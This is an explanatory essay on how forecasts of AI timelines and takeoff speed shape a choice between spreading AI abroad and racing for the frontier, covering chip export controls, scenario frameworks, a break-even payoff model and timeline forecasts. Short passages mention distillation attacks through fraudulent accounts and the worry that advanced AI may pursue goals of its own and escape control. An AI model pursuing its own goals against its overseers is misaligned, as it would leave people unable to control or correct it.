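# How AI timelines and takeoff speed decide between spreading AI worldwide and racing for the frontier

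## What the two strategies are and which forecasts they rest on

Governments treat artificial intelligence (AI) as a source of both wealth and military power, and the United States and China, home to most of the leading developers, compete over it openly. A country in that position can follow one of two broad strategies. An adoption-first strategy gives priority to having the country's AI technology widely used, at home and abroad. A frontier-first strategy gives priority to building and holding the most capable AI systems, known as the frontier. Almost every government able to pursue both aims wants both, but it has to choose which to put first because both need the same chips, electricity and public money, and because a sale that wins a foreign customer may also equip a rival.

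Which aim deserves priority depends heavily on forecasts. Most of the argument concerns transformative AI, meaning AI that would affect the economy and power about as much as the industrial revolution did. A government has reason to put nearly all its resources into the frontier if it expects transformative AI within two years and believes the first country to have it will keep widening its lead. If it expects decades of useful but ordinary progress instead, it has reason to look for customers abroad.

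### Chips, models and export controls

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. Developers set these numbers through training, which involves running enormous amounts of calculation over text, images and other data. Using the finished model to answer a question is called inference, and each use requires computing power. Both training and inference run on specialized chips, chiefly graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia, which operators install by the thousand in data centers. The computing power these chips provide is usually called "compute".

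Training a model with more compute generally makes it better. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, illustrates this with round numbers in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*: a model that cost $1 million to train might solve 20 percent of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40 percent and a $100 million model 60 percent. Better methods keep lowering the cost of reaching each level of performance, but he argues that companies spend the savings on training smarter models.

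Some developers keep their models' weights on their own servers and sell access. Others publish the weights. Anyone with enough chips can run these open-weight models and train away their safeguards.

Export controls require a company to get a government license before selling certain goods abroad. The United States has applied them to advanced AI chips bound for China since October 2022. By late 2026, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), the license requirement covered about 40 countries, as well as companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. A November 2026 rule added five countries and extended the requirement to chips bound for foreign data centers that supply large amounts of compute to Chinese companies.

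### Two ideas of winning

The strategies differ in what they fund, sell, withhold and measure. In the table, "AI stack" means the chips, data centers, models, security and applications needed to deliver AI.

| | Adoption-first | Frontier-first |
|---|---|---|
| Funds | Use of AI in firms and agencies, export finance, data centers in partner countries | Large training clusters and their power supply, research, security at the labs |
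| Exports | As much of the AI stack as foreign customers will buy | Chips and model access for trusted partners, on conditions |
| Restricts | Little beyond the very best chips for rivals | Rivals' access to advanced chips, chipmaking machines and leading models |
| Counts as winning | The share of the world's AI use that runs on its technology | The length of its lead in capability, in months or years |

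Sriram Krishnan put the adoption-first idea most plainly in September 2025, when he was the White House's senior policy adviser on AI. He said the race covers chips, models and applications, and "the metric is market share". *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (Axios, 2025) reports that he suggested measuring that share in tokens, the small fragments of text that a model reads and produces. Nobody has a good count of tokens, especially for Chinese systems. Krishnan left government at the end of June 2026, according to *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down* (Constantin, 2026).

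The frontier-first case comes mainly from the labs. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that the political systems where the most advanced AI is built will shape the rules for its use. It also argues that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China by 2028. To secure that lead, Anthropic wants tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and action against distillation attacks, in which a rival uses thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect a model's answers and trains its own model on them. This policy would suit Anthropic's business, since it sells frontier models, just as wide exports would suit Nvidia's.

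The two camps overlap. Anthropic also urges the government to promote exports of American AI, and Krishnan acknowledged in 2025 a "bipartisan and broad concern" about what might happen to advanced GPUs once they were inside China. But the strategies conflict over particular shipments. At the conference where Krishnan spoke of market share, Amodei said that selling advanced chips to China was "mortgaging our future as a country", according to Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025). He argued that the chips help Chinese developers improve models that compete with American ones. Krishnan answered that each sale takes revenue from Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, and so slows its progress.

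Amodei is right that buying a chip does not commit the buyer to the seller's models. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025) contrasts AI with 5G telephone networks, where a country that bought Huawei's equipment had to take Huawei's software too. Of 103 Chinese AI models from 2024, 100 were trained on American hardware. Even Dean Ball, the main staff author of the executive order that promotes AI exports, has conceded that the United States might subsidize data centers abroad and then find them running Chinese models. This evidence does not refute Krishnan's measure if it counts tokens from American models, but it is a reason not to use chip sales as a stand-in.

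### Five races under one name

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "race". In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Colin Kahl, a former head of policy at the Pentagon, and Jim Mitre of the research organization RAND distinguish five contests between the United States and China. The first is the race to innovate by reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that could outthink the smartest humans. This is what most people mean by "the AI race". The second is to bring AI into the armed forces and intelligence agencies. The third is to bring it into the whole economy, including factories, while coping with the disruption to jobs. The fourth is to supply the world's AI infrastructure and set its technical standards. The fifth is a race to the bottom on safety, which both countries should want to avoid.

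A frontier-first strategy aims at the first of these and an adoption-first strategy at the third and fourth. Military use depends on both, since an army needs good models and the procurement rules and habits that let it use them. Kahl and Mitre judge that the United States holds a narrow lead in innovation and a more precarious position in the other areas. China installs more industrial robots than any other country, and it offers "good enough" systems and subsidized infrastructure to developing countries that American investors neglect. They therefore recommend measures from both strategies, combining strict export controls and better security at the labs with public finance for digital infrastructure in Africa, Asia and Latin America.

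Anthropic has a similar list of four fronts: intelligence, domestic adoption, global distribution and political resilience. It ranks intelligence first because better models drive adoption and sales as well as military power. Kahl and Mitre doubt that the first mover's advantage will be decisive, because frontier models are becoming easier to obtain. So the two sides agree on what the contests are, but their forecasts differ on whether winning one would lead to winning the others.

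### The four forecasts

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of capability. Amodei wrote in January 2025 that AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" would most likely come in 2026 or 2027, and Anthropic's paper of May 2026 expects transformative AI by 2028. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, replied in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* that the effect on national power may be ten years away or more. He argued that the timeline affects the case for chip controls. The controls hold back Chinese developers now, while their drawbacks build up slowly. The main drawback is that they encourage China to develop its own advanced chips and a supply chain that later controls cannot affect. These drawbacks hardly matter over two years, but over ten years they matter much more and the benefits matter less.

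Takeoff speed is how fast AI capability rises once AI does much of the work of improving AI. A lead of a few months at the right moment could grow into an enormous gap if each generation of systems quickly designs a much better successor, but it stays at a few months if improvement still has to wait for new chips and long experiments.

The strategies also rest on forecasts of how easily China can catch up. American and Chinese evidence on this is hard to compare, but Anthropic and Kahl and Mitre all put the best Chinese models only months behind the best American ones. Anthropic attributes the small gap largely to smuggled chips, rented data centers outside China and distillation, which means a determined government could widen it, while Kahl and Mitre point to China's own innovation as well as to theft of intellectual property. To the extent that Chinese developers keep up through their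 own innovation, tighter controls will delay them less.

The last forecast is how fast AI will diffuse, meaning how quickly firms, agencies and people will put it to use. Anthropic expects a government to field a new military capability "in weeks, not years". Ding's theory of great-power competition gives more weight to the spread of technologies than to their invention. He found that electrification changed armed forces over decades, mostly through communications, transport and logistics. Where diffusion is slow, the inventor gains little from an early lead until organizations have reorganized their work, and a rival that reorganizes faster can overtake it.

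Whether a lead in AI becomes a decisive strategic advantage, one large enough for its holder to overcome all rivals if it chooses, depends on three of these forecasts. Takeoff must be fast for the lead to grow large, catching up must be hard for the lead to last, and at least the military uses of AI must spread quickly for the holder to act in time. Timelines don't have to be short, though the idea of short timelines reached Washington together with the idea of a decisive advantage.

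### How the forecasts reached Washington

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing to China back to 2017, when China's State Council set the goal of making the country a world leader in AI by 2030. In 2021, a US national commission led by former Google head Eric Schmidt called for a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. The Biden administration imposed sweeping chip controls in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Senior officials then took the prospect of AGI much more seriously, and the ideas of short timelines, fast takeoff and decisive strategic advantage became popular in policy circles.

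The writer Dan Wang, whom the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* quotes at length, traces the phrase "decisive strategic advantage" to *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The idea became part of a simple case for policy, that AGI is close, the first country to reach it will dominate, and the United States must therefore deny China the chips. Two 2024 essays brought this argument to a wider public. Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* proposed that a coalition of democracies scale up quickly while restricting rivals' access to chips. *Situational Awareness*, by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, called for a trillion-dollar build-out of compute and power.

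Transformer's account is both a history and a polemic. It argues that technology companies promoted the race to win contracts and lighter regulation, and that the idea of a race misrepresents China, whose main AI plan concerns applications across industry and never mentions AGI. It also discloses that Transformer's main funder, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, financed two of the think tanks that shaped Biden-era policy. Its chronology is still useful, and suggests some caution about the thesis, because the first controls came before the surge of official interest in AGI. A belief in imminent AGI can therefore explain only part of them.

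The reaction came when the Trump administration took office in January 2025. It still wanted to win the AI race but changed what counted as winning. Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong", and David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, defined victory as a world that runs on American rather than Chinese technology. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 made exporting the full American AI stack a national aim, and in December the administration allowed approved Chinese buyers to purchase Nvidia's H200, a chip it had previously kept from China. Outside government, McDonald and Burrows argued in *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* that the ability to deploy AI at scale matters far more than having the most powerful model. Krishnan's dismissal of imminent AGI is also a forecast, and a policy that relies on it is as exposed to error as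 one that relies on Amodei's.

By the autumn of 2026 official language had partly returned to its earlier position. In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force to keep the country ahead. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* quotes Clayton as saying, "The risk of not being first is high." The tighter chip rule followed in November.

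### Short is not the same as fast

Officials tended to accept or reject the forecasts together. But the date advanced AI arrives implies nothing about how fast it will improve afterwards, as two invented cases can illustrate.

A short timeline can come with a slow takeoff. In 2028, for example, a model could do the work of almost any office professional, while every further improvement still required a new generation of chips, bigger data centers and months of experiments that AI labor could not speed up. Rivals would reach the same level a year later, the leader would never get too far ahead to catch, and most of the gain would go to the countries that put the systems to work. Amodei's January 2025 essay is compatible with this scenario. He was confident enough about the timeline to name 2026 or 2027, but he described a self-reinforcing lead only as a possibility.

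The timeline could also be long and the takeoff fast. Suppose present methods level off, AI remains a handy tool through the 2030s, and researchers find the missing idea in 2045. By then chips are cheap and plentiful, and systems that can redesign themselves go from roughly human research ability to far beyond it in a few weeks. A government that had spent those two decades seeking customers for its AI would have been right for nearly all of that time, but might still lose everything at the end. Wang describes a takeoff in which superintelligence follows within weeks or hours of AI crossing a certain threshold, and that argument applies whether AI crosses it early or late.

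Wang accepts that superintelligence may come but doubts that it would bring a decisive advantage, because he expects Chinese developers to follow closely. He therefore recommends more electricity, more manufacturing and wider use of AI across society. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, and his co-author Tal Feldman allow for mixed forecasts like his by planning for eight possible worlds instead of two.

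## How a forecast turns into a choice of strategy

Sullivan and Feldman described their eight worlds in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, published in Foreign Affairs in January 2026. They begin by complaining that people recommend AI strategies without saying which future they expect. Those who put frontier research first assume that breakthroughs build on one another and are hard to copy, while those who want to spread American systems abroad often assume the opposite. Two such people can argue at length about policy when they actually disagree about the future.

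### Eight worlds

The framework has three axes with two positions each. One axis is the nature of AI progress, and its positions are superintelligence and "bounded and jagged" intelligence. Sullivan and Feldman define superintelligence as AI that far outpaces humans and can keep improving itself. In the bounded and jagged case, progress stalls for a long time, and systems that excel at mathematics or coding remain weak in judgment or physical work.

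Another axis is how easily a rival can catch up. Catching up is easy if spies can steal a model's weights, or if distillation and clever training on older chips can reproduce its abilities, but hard if those abilities depend on hardware, data and expertise that a thief can't steal along with the model. The remaining axis is whether China is racing for the frontier or focusing on adoption while it waits to copy American advances.

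| World | AI progress | Catching up | China | Recommended United States policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Consider a national crash program, tighten export controls to the limit, harden the labs, negotiate with China on loss of control |
| Two | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | Guard the lead, slow down where safety requires it, give allies selective access |
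| Three | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Race defensively, build resilience to attack, work with China to keep the technology from rogue actors |
| Four | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | Use any brief lead to build defenses and safeguards, invest in robotics, spread American systems before China fills the gap |
| Five | Bounded and jagged | Hard | Racing | Fund research steadily, push adoption at home and abroad, keep export controls that do not hinder deployment |
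| Six | Bounded and jagged | Hard | Not racing | Use a comfortable lead for medicine, education and industry, and export safe systems without hurrying |
| Seven | Bounded and jagged | Easy | Racing | Make diffusion a pillar of foreign policy, finance data centers abroad, open or license safe models |
| Eight | Bounded and jagged | Easy | Not racing | Make American and allied systems the default infrastructure for global industry |

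Most frontier-first arguments assume World One. In that world, the United States might need a second Manhattan Project, with public money, military secrecy and perhaps wider use of the Defense Production Act of 1950, which gives the president broad powers over industry. Officials would have to choose between a single central project, which is easier to guard, and several competing labs, which might succeed sooner. They would also tighten export controls at every layer of the chip supply chain, as far as they could enforce them, and protect model weights, training data and data centers against theft and sabotage.

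American officials would also have to deal with Beijing, because both governments could lose control of the AI they were building. Sullivan and Feldman consider an agreement to limit development until safety work catches up, but they expect it to be fragile, since verification would be difficult and each side could gain by cheating. If the United States built such AI first, it might have only a short time to decide whether to stop others from following. Some theorists believe that nobody could close the gap once AI began to improve itself. Sullivan and Feldman treat that as the extreme case of hard catch-up, not the baseline.

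World Three differs from World One only in that copying is easy. The main task is then to prepare computer networks, public health, infrastructure and the armed forces for a world in which many actors have superintelligence. Sullivan and Feldman would still have the United States race, but defensively, because even a short period behind would leave it vulnerable and because a small head start matters more when progress compounds. A single national champion would add little security, since rivals would soon copy whatever it built. Many developers would fail once superintelligence became a commodity, and the rest would survive more because of better business models than better AI.

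The value of chip controls in World Three depends on why copying is easy. If China has built its own supply of capable chips, the controls achieve almost nothing and the contest shifts to deploying AI worldwide. If China relies on distillation, theft or the spread of know-how, the controls still slow it down somewhat. A deal with Beijing is somewhat more likely than in World One, since both governments would want to keep the technology from terrorists and rogue states.

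In World Seven, China is still racing and copying is still easy, but AI progress is limited. No country can monopolize the technology for long, so the advantage goes to whoever develops and sells it faster. Private investors would probably spend too little on research that competitors could copy. Sullivan and Feldman would give more money and a broader mandate to the Development Finance Corporation, the American agency that invests in developing countries, to help build data centers, networks and regional AI systems. They suggest releasing or widely licensing safe versions of important models, to run on American or allied platforms. Secrecy would achieve little, and in extreme cases export controls could damage the diffusion effort. The government would still have to match China's pace of innovation to protect its military and intelligence advantages.

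A forecast of superintelligence is not enough to justify a frontier-first strategy. In World Four, superintelligence is possible, but China would probably sell cheap versions of American breakthroughs around the world and build them into robots. The United States would then need to win customers as well as reach the frontier. A forecast of limited AI does not remove the case for frontier research either, and that research continues in Worlds Five and Seven.

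The framework does not specify when superintelligence would arrive, so World One covers both arrival in two years and arrival in twenty, though a crash program suited to the first case could run out of resources long before the second. The framework also has no axis for how quickly firms and agencies adopt AI. Sullivan and Feldman say more axes could be added. Timing is the most important omission for a government deciding what to fund this year.

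### Timeline against takeoff

In *Chip Production Policy Won't Matter as Much as You'd Think*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, David Manheim uses a diagram that sets AI timelines against takeoff speed to test the idea that a country can win the AI race by controlling where chips are made.

Manheim argues that if takeoff is both soon and fast, the policy comes too late. New chip factories and power plants take years to build, so decisions about them affect the next decade, not the period before 2028. If progress is gradual, by which he means that AI adds between 1 and 5 percent to annual economic growth by 2030, the policy matters little. Models would spread everywhere long before differences in growth gave any country a decisive advantage, and the gains would go to whoever used AI most. If China let its factories automate with American models while the United States stopped its own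 companies from doing so, Chinese industry would pay for the models and get the growth.

Manheim revised part of this in response to comments. Peter, a commenter who works on chip export policy, objected that timelines are not simply short or long. He thought China was unlikely to catch up in chipmaking before 2035, so export controls could matter a lot until then. He also argued that owning chips can't be separated from adopting AI, because with ten times China's compute, the United States could run ten times as many AI agents even if the two countries' models were equally good.

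Another commenter, Erich Grunewald, estimated in 2025 that new controls on finished chips could affect Chinese models by 2027, while new controls on chipmaking machines would do so only around 2030. Manheim accepted these estimates and added a note to his post that chip export controls probably would matter, but that chip production policy still would not matter much. He argued that machine controls that start to have an effect in 2030 would be too late for people who expect the decisive events by then.

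So policymakers have to compare a forecast with how long each policy takes to work. A measure helps only if it takes effect before takeoff and before rivals find a way around it. *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, a brief from the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), calls the timeline the most crucial factor in export policy. It reports that the technology writer Ben Thompson would drop the controls on finished chips and strengthen those on chipmaking machines. On Grunewald's estimates, that combination is reasonable for someone who expects a long timeline, because machine controls work slowly but can go on limiting China's chip supply for many years. Someone who expects transformative AI within two or three years has more reason to restrict the chips themselves.

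### A break-even probability

A government rarely knows which future it faces, so it has to weigh each one by its probability. The following model does this for two simplified futures: a slow world, with a long timeline and gradual progress, and a fast world, with a short timeline and fast takeoff. The payoffs are assumed and only illustrate the reasoning.

| | Slow world | Fast world |
|---|---|---|
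| Adoption-first | 60 | 10 |
| Frontier-first | 20 | 70 |

Let p be the probability of the fast world, so that the slow world has probability 1 − p. The expected payoff of each strategy is its average over the two worlds, weighted by these probabilities:

Adoption-first: 60(1 − p) + 10p = 60 − 50p

Frontier-first: 20(1 − p) + 70p = 20 + 50p

The strategies are equally good when 60 − 50p = 20 + 50p, which gives p = 0.4. This is the break-even probability, written p*. It can also be worked out directly from the differences between the payoffs:

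p* = (60 − 20) / ((60 − 20) + (70 − 10)) = 40/100 = 0.4

The numerator, 40, is what a government loses by choosing frontier-first in a slow world. The denominator adds the 60 it loses by choosing adoption-first in a fast one. The larger this second loss is, the less likely a fast world has to be to justify choosing frontier-first.

An official who gives the fast world a 30 percent chance should choose adoption-first, which yields 45 on average, compared with 35 for frontier-first. At 50 percent, frontier-first yields 45 and adoption-first yields 35. The two strategies are equal at 40 percent, so an official whose forecast is between 40 and 50 percent should put the frontier first even though they think the slow world is more likely. Large differences between forecasts don't always change the choice. Forecasts of 45 and 90 percent both favor frontier-first, while forecasts of 35 and 45 percent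 favor different strategies.

Now suppose rivals copy the lead soon after the leader gains it, so that frontier-first yields only 25 in the fast world. The break-even probability rises:

p* = (60 − 20) / ((60 − 20) + (25 − 10)) = 40/55 ≈ 0.73

An official who gives the fast world a 60 percent chance would now choose adoption-first, even though their forecast of AI progress hasn't changed. This is the difference between Worlds One and Three in numbers. If the lead has an even chance of holding, the payoff in the fast world averages 47.5 and the break-even probability is about 0.52.

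A forecast of fast takeoff that gives the United States reason to race may not give a smaller country reason to do the same. Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations argues in *The AI Balance of Power* that middle powers such as India or Japan will never catch up if AI development keeps requiring colossal amounts of power, compute and capital, and AI becomes able to improve itself rapidly. A country that cannot reach the frontier alone may get a payoff of only 5 from racing in the fast world. If adoption gives it 10 there and also does better than racing in the slow world, adoption-first is the better strategy however likely the fast world is.

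### Whose payoffs?

The payoff of 70 is the easiest number to dispute, because it depends on the winner of the race being able to control what it has built. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that advanced AI systems will probably have goals of their own, so using them to gain a decisive strategic advantage "may be a fundamentally flawed strategy". Manheim thinks that on the shortest timelines, international cooperation against loss of control would matter most and fights over hardware would do more harm than good.

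*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) estimates the risk of catastrophe using a model of competing labs. In its baseline, the risk is 75 percent if labs race and 6 percent if they coordinate. Doubling the length of a full-speed takeoff from 18 to 36 months lowers the risk with coordination to 4 percent but leaves the risk with racing at 75 percent. These numbers come from a calibrated model and are not real-world forecasts, but they show how much the payoffs could change.

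A danger that the government cannot influence still weakens the case for racing, because it reduces what there is to win. Suppose a race among others would bring a 75 percent risk of catastrophe whichever strategy this government chose, and a catastrophe would leave everyone with a payoff of zero. The payoffs in the fast world would fall from 70 and 10 to 17.5 and 2.5. The difference between them would be 15, the same as when rivals copy the lead, so the break-even probability would again be about 0.73.

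Danger weighs more heavily against racing when the government's own racing adds to it. Suppose a catastrophe has a payoff of −100 and happens only if the government races. Frontier-first then loses its advantage, even if a fast world is certain, once racing raises the chance of catastrophe by more than about 35 percentage points. If the payoff is −1,000, an increase of less than 6 points is enough. Most of the disagreement is then about how bad a catastrophe would be and how much one country's restraint would reduce its probability.

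*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) finds a similar threshold with game theory. It models a frontrunner and a laggard, using a 15 percent risk of catastrophe taken from surveys of experts, to find how bad each country must consider a loss of control before it prefers to pause. If both consider it bad enough, neither gains meaningfully from racing. But their thresholds can differ, so the frontrunner may be willing to pause while the laggard still wants to close the gap. An American government that judges its own incentives correctly could therefore still misjudge China's.

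People who agree on every forecast can still choose different strategies because their values differ. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note that a government official and a venture capitalist may draw different conclusions from the same forecast because they weigh security risks and the benefits of innovation differently. They also match each camp of forecasters to a policy. For those who expect AGI soon through continued scaling and rapid takeoff, that policy is urgent investment in safety and preparation for rapid social change. Racing China is another possible response to the same forecast, but it needs a separate argument.

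### When the choice changes the odds

The break-even formula uses one probability for both strategies, which assumes that the government's choice does not affect how likely the fast world is. But a frontier-first strategy pays for research and data centers that may make that world more likely. Sullivan and Feldman acknowledge that policy can shape which future occurs, at least on the margins. Export controls can make catching up harder, and Beijing's decision to race will depend partly on how it judges AI progress. In World Two, they expect China to start racing almost immediately if the United States reaches superintelligence. A government pursuing superintelligence therefore cannot safely assume that China will stay out of the race.

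The model can allow for this by using a separate probability for each strategy. Suppose the fast world has a 30 percent chance if the government puts adoption first and a 55 percent chance if it races. Adoption-first then yields 60 − 50 × 0.30 = 45, and frontier-first yields 20 + 50 × 0.55 = 47.5. In the original formula, which used 30 percent for both strategies, adoption-first scored higher. Frontier-first now wins by a small margin because racing raises the chance of the fast world, where racing is the better strategy.

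It works in the other direction too. If the fast world has a 45 percent chance under frontier-first but only 20 percent under adoption-first, then adoption-first yields 50 and frontier-first 42.5. A government that used a forecast of 45 percent for both strategies would have chosen frontier-first. With the original payoffs, frontier-first is better only when the fast world's probabilities under the two strategies add up to more than 80 percent.

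Officials need forecasts that are conditional on policy. Sarma and colleagues recommend asking how timelines and capabilities would change under different investment, strategic or diplomatic choices. They find that decision-makers have often neglected forecasts, partly because a bare probability doesn't show whether a given action would change it. Conditional forecasts are harder to produce, and they are harder to check because only one of the policies will be tried.

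Companies create a similar loop, in which predictions of AGI and spending on AI reinforce each other. Sarma and colleagues point out that the firms that invest most in AI often also predict the earliest arrival of AGI. But a firm may also spend heavily because it fears being second, even if it hasn't concluded that AGI is near. Rising investment is good evidence that more compute is coming, but weaker evidence that the forecast behind it is right.

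### Choosing a forecast to suit the policy

People may also start from the policy they want and choose a forecast to support it. This is easy near the break-even threshold, where a small change in the forecast is enough to change which strategy the formula favors. An advocate of racing who privately gives the fast world a 35 percent chance only has to say 45 percent, and few listeners could show that the higher number was wrong.

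Both sides have commercial interests that could bias their forecasts, as Anthropic and Nvidia illustrate. ICLE quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who takes the short timelines of AI chief executives seriously but adds a few years because they have "different incentives". This correction is sensible but rough, because an incentive to exaggerate doesn't show that a forecast is false, and nobody knows how many years to add.

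The idea of an AI race has been used to argue for opposite policies. Foreign Affairs' *The Real AI Race* reports that in May 2025 Sacks cited the need "to win the AI race" to justify exporting advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Amodei has used the race with China to argue for withholding chips. Their policies concern different buyers and could in principle be combined, but a government cannot decide whether to sell chips based only on the goal of winning the race.

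The arguments for the chip controls have also changed while the controls remained. In a 2025 interview with Sullivan on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, the host Nathan Labenz said that defenders of the controls had first wanted to keep advanced military applications from China, then frontier models, and most recently the ability to run as many AI workers as the United States. Labenz expected the controls to work under short timelines but was less sure about a world without AGI in 2030, since China might have built its own chip industry by then. Sullivan replied that generative AI had changed the government's view of which technologies mattered for security, which could be a good reason for the arguments to change. But since the controls have stayed in place through several justifications, they may not depend on any of them.

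Sullivan's defense of the controls relied little on dates. He considered transformative AI within a couple of years a distinct possibility but not a certainty, and he called it common sense not to give a serious competitor an input for its military. That argument applies under almost any timeline, but it leaves out the slow-building drawbacks of withholding chips that Ding describes.

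## When transformative AI is expected, and what can pay off before then

Sullivan could defend chip controls without saying when transformative AI would arrive. But a government deciding whether to subsidize exports or build chip factories needs an estimated date, because such projects take years to produce results. Published forecasts range from 2027 to the next century.

### The forecasts in late 2026

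The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. Roughly, a company with one would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also see a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

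Their forecasts had moved by years in less than three months. In August Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave the superhuman researcher a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. Eli Lifland's median, the date by which he gives it a 50 percent chance of arriving, moved from about 2030 to 2027. The main cause was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that tests AI capabilities, had spent 11 weeks investigating how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration, so AI alone would have raised the pace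 to about 1.7 times the old one. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the group's model, the chance of that happening by November had been less than 4 percent.

This is a lot to rest on one investigation of one company. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of it had several plausible interpretations. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, though METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not. Lifland and colleagues also tried several simple extrapolations, which mostly put the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. But these extrapolations largely use the same Anthropic data, so their agreement adds less support than it seems to. The blogger Zvi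 Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thinks forecasters should have shortened their timelines months ago, but puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent.

Other forecasters use different methods. Metaculus combines predictions from users of its forecasting website. The Forecasting Research Institute questions a panel of AI experts, along with "superforecasters" who have strong records of predicting world events, and published its latest results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). AI Impacts, a research group, surveys large numbers of AI researchers. Sarma and colleagues summarize its 2023 survey, which was the most recent of that size when they wrote in early 2026. The labs also publish dates, though OpenAI's is a target it set for itself. At Google DeepMind, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) write in *An Approach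 to Technical AGI Safety and Security* that powerful AI by 2030 is "plausible" and that they are highly uncertain, which is a much weaker claim than a median of 2030.

| Forecaster and date | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that can replace all human researchers at a leading AI company | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| OpenAI, 2026 | An AI researcher that can advance deep learning and AI alignment | Target of March 2028 |
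| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI", by the site's own criteria | August 2028 |
| Shah and colleagues, April 2025 | Powerful AI, up to the level of the top 1 percent of skilled adults on many non-physical tasks | Plausible by 2030 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | The "first general AI system", by stricter criteria | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines that outperform humans at every task | 50 percent chance by 2047 |
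| Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026 | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, if it arrives before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Full automation of labor | 50 percent chance by 2116 |

### Why the dates differ by decades

Much of the disagreement between forecasts comes from definitions. AI Impacts got a median of 2047 when it asked about machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 when it asked about full automation of labor. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three dates: when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it; when companies build it into widely used products; and when it measurably changes productivity, jobs or the balance of power. These dates can be far apart. In American manufacturing, the productivity gains from electricity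 came two to four decades after factories first adopted it, although software delivered over the internet spreads much faster than electric motors did. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

A government therefore has to pick the forecast that matches its policy. One that wants to protect a research lead should look at when superhuman AI researchers are expected, while one that wants to sell AI to foreign hospitals and ministries has until AI transforms those markets.

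Differing definitions explain only part of the disagreement about when AGI will arrive. Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training, in the same organizations and with the same data, still reach very different dates. The main disagreement is over whether more compute and data, with incremental improvements to current methods, will be enough for AGI. People who think so tend to expect it in the late 2020s or early 2030s, while those who think it needs substantially new ideas give dates from the 2030s to the 2050s or later.

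Extrapolation favors the first group because it assumes that trends continue, so it can miss both plateaus and breakthroughs. A weakness of expert judgment is that forecasters have tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years away whenever asked, though the evidence for this pattern is limited. The slower forecasts have also been moving toward the faster ones. The Metaculus median for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, and the AI Impacts median moved 13 years earlier between its 2022 and 2023 surveys.

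Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders slightly overestimated it, as what they expected within six months generally took between six and 18. This is only a moderate reason to shift the dates around 2050 earlier, because someone can predict next year's test scores well and still be wrong about how many more years of progress general intelligence requires.

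The forecasts also depend on conditions, and several of the dates would be later without them. Since August, the AI Futures Project's forecasts have assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. It may well go slower, because Amodei has called for a voluntary slowdown across the industry. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed. The Forecasting Research Institute's medians assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which its panel gave only an 80 percent chance.

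### METR's time horizon

Before November, many forecasters relied on a METR measurement called the time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, has AI models attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve relating each model's success rate to task length. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to work that takes a person two hours, however long the model takes.

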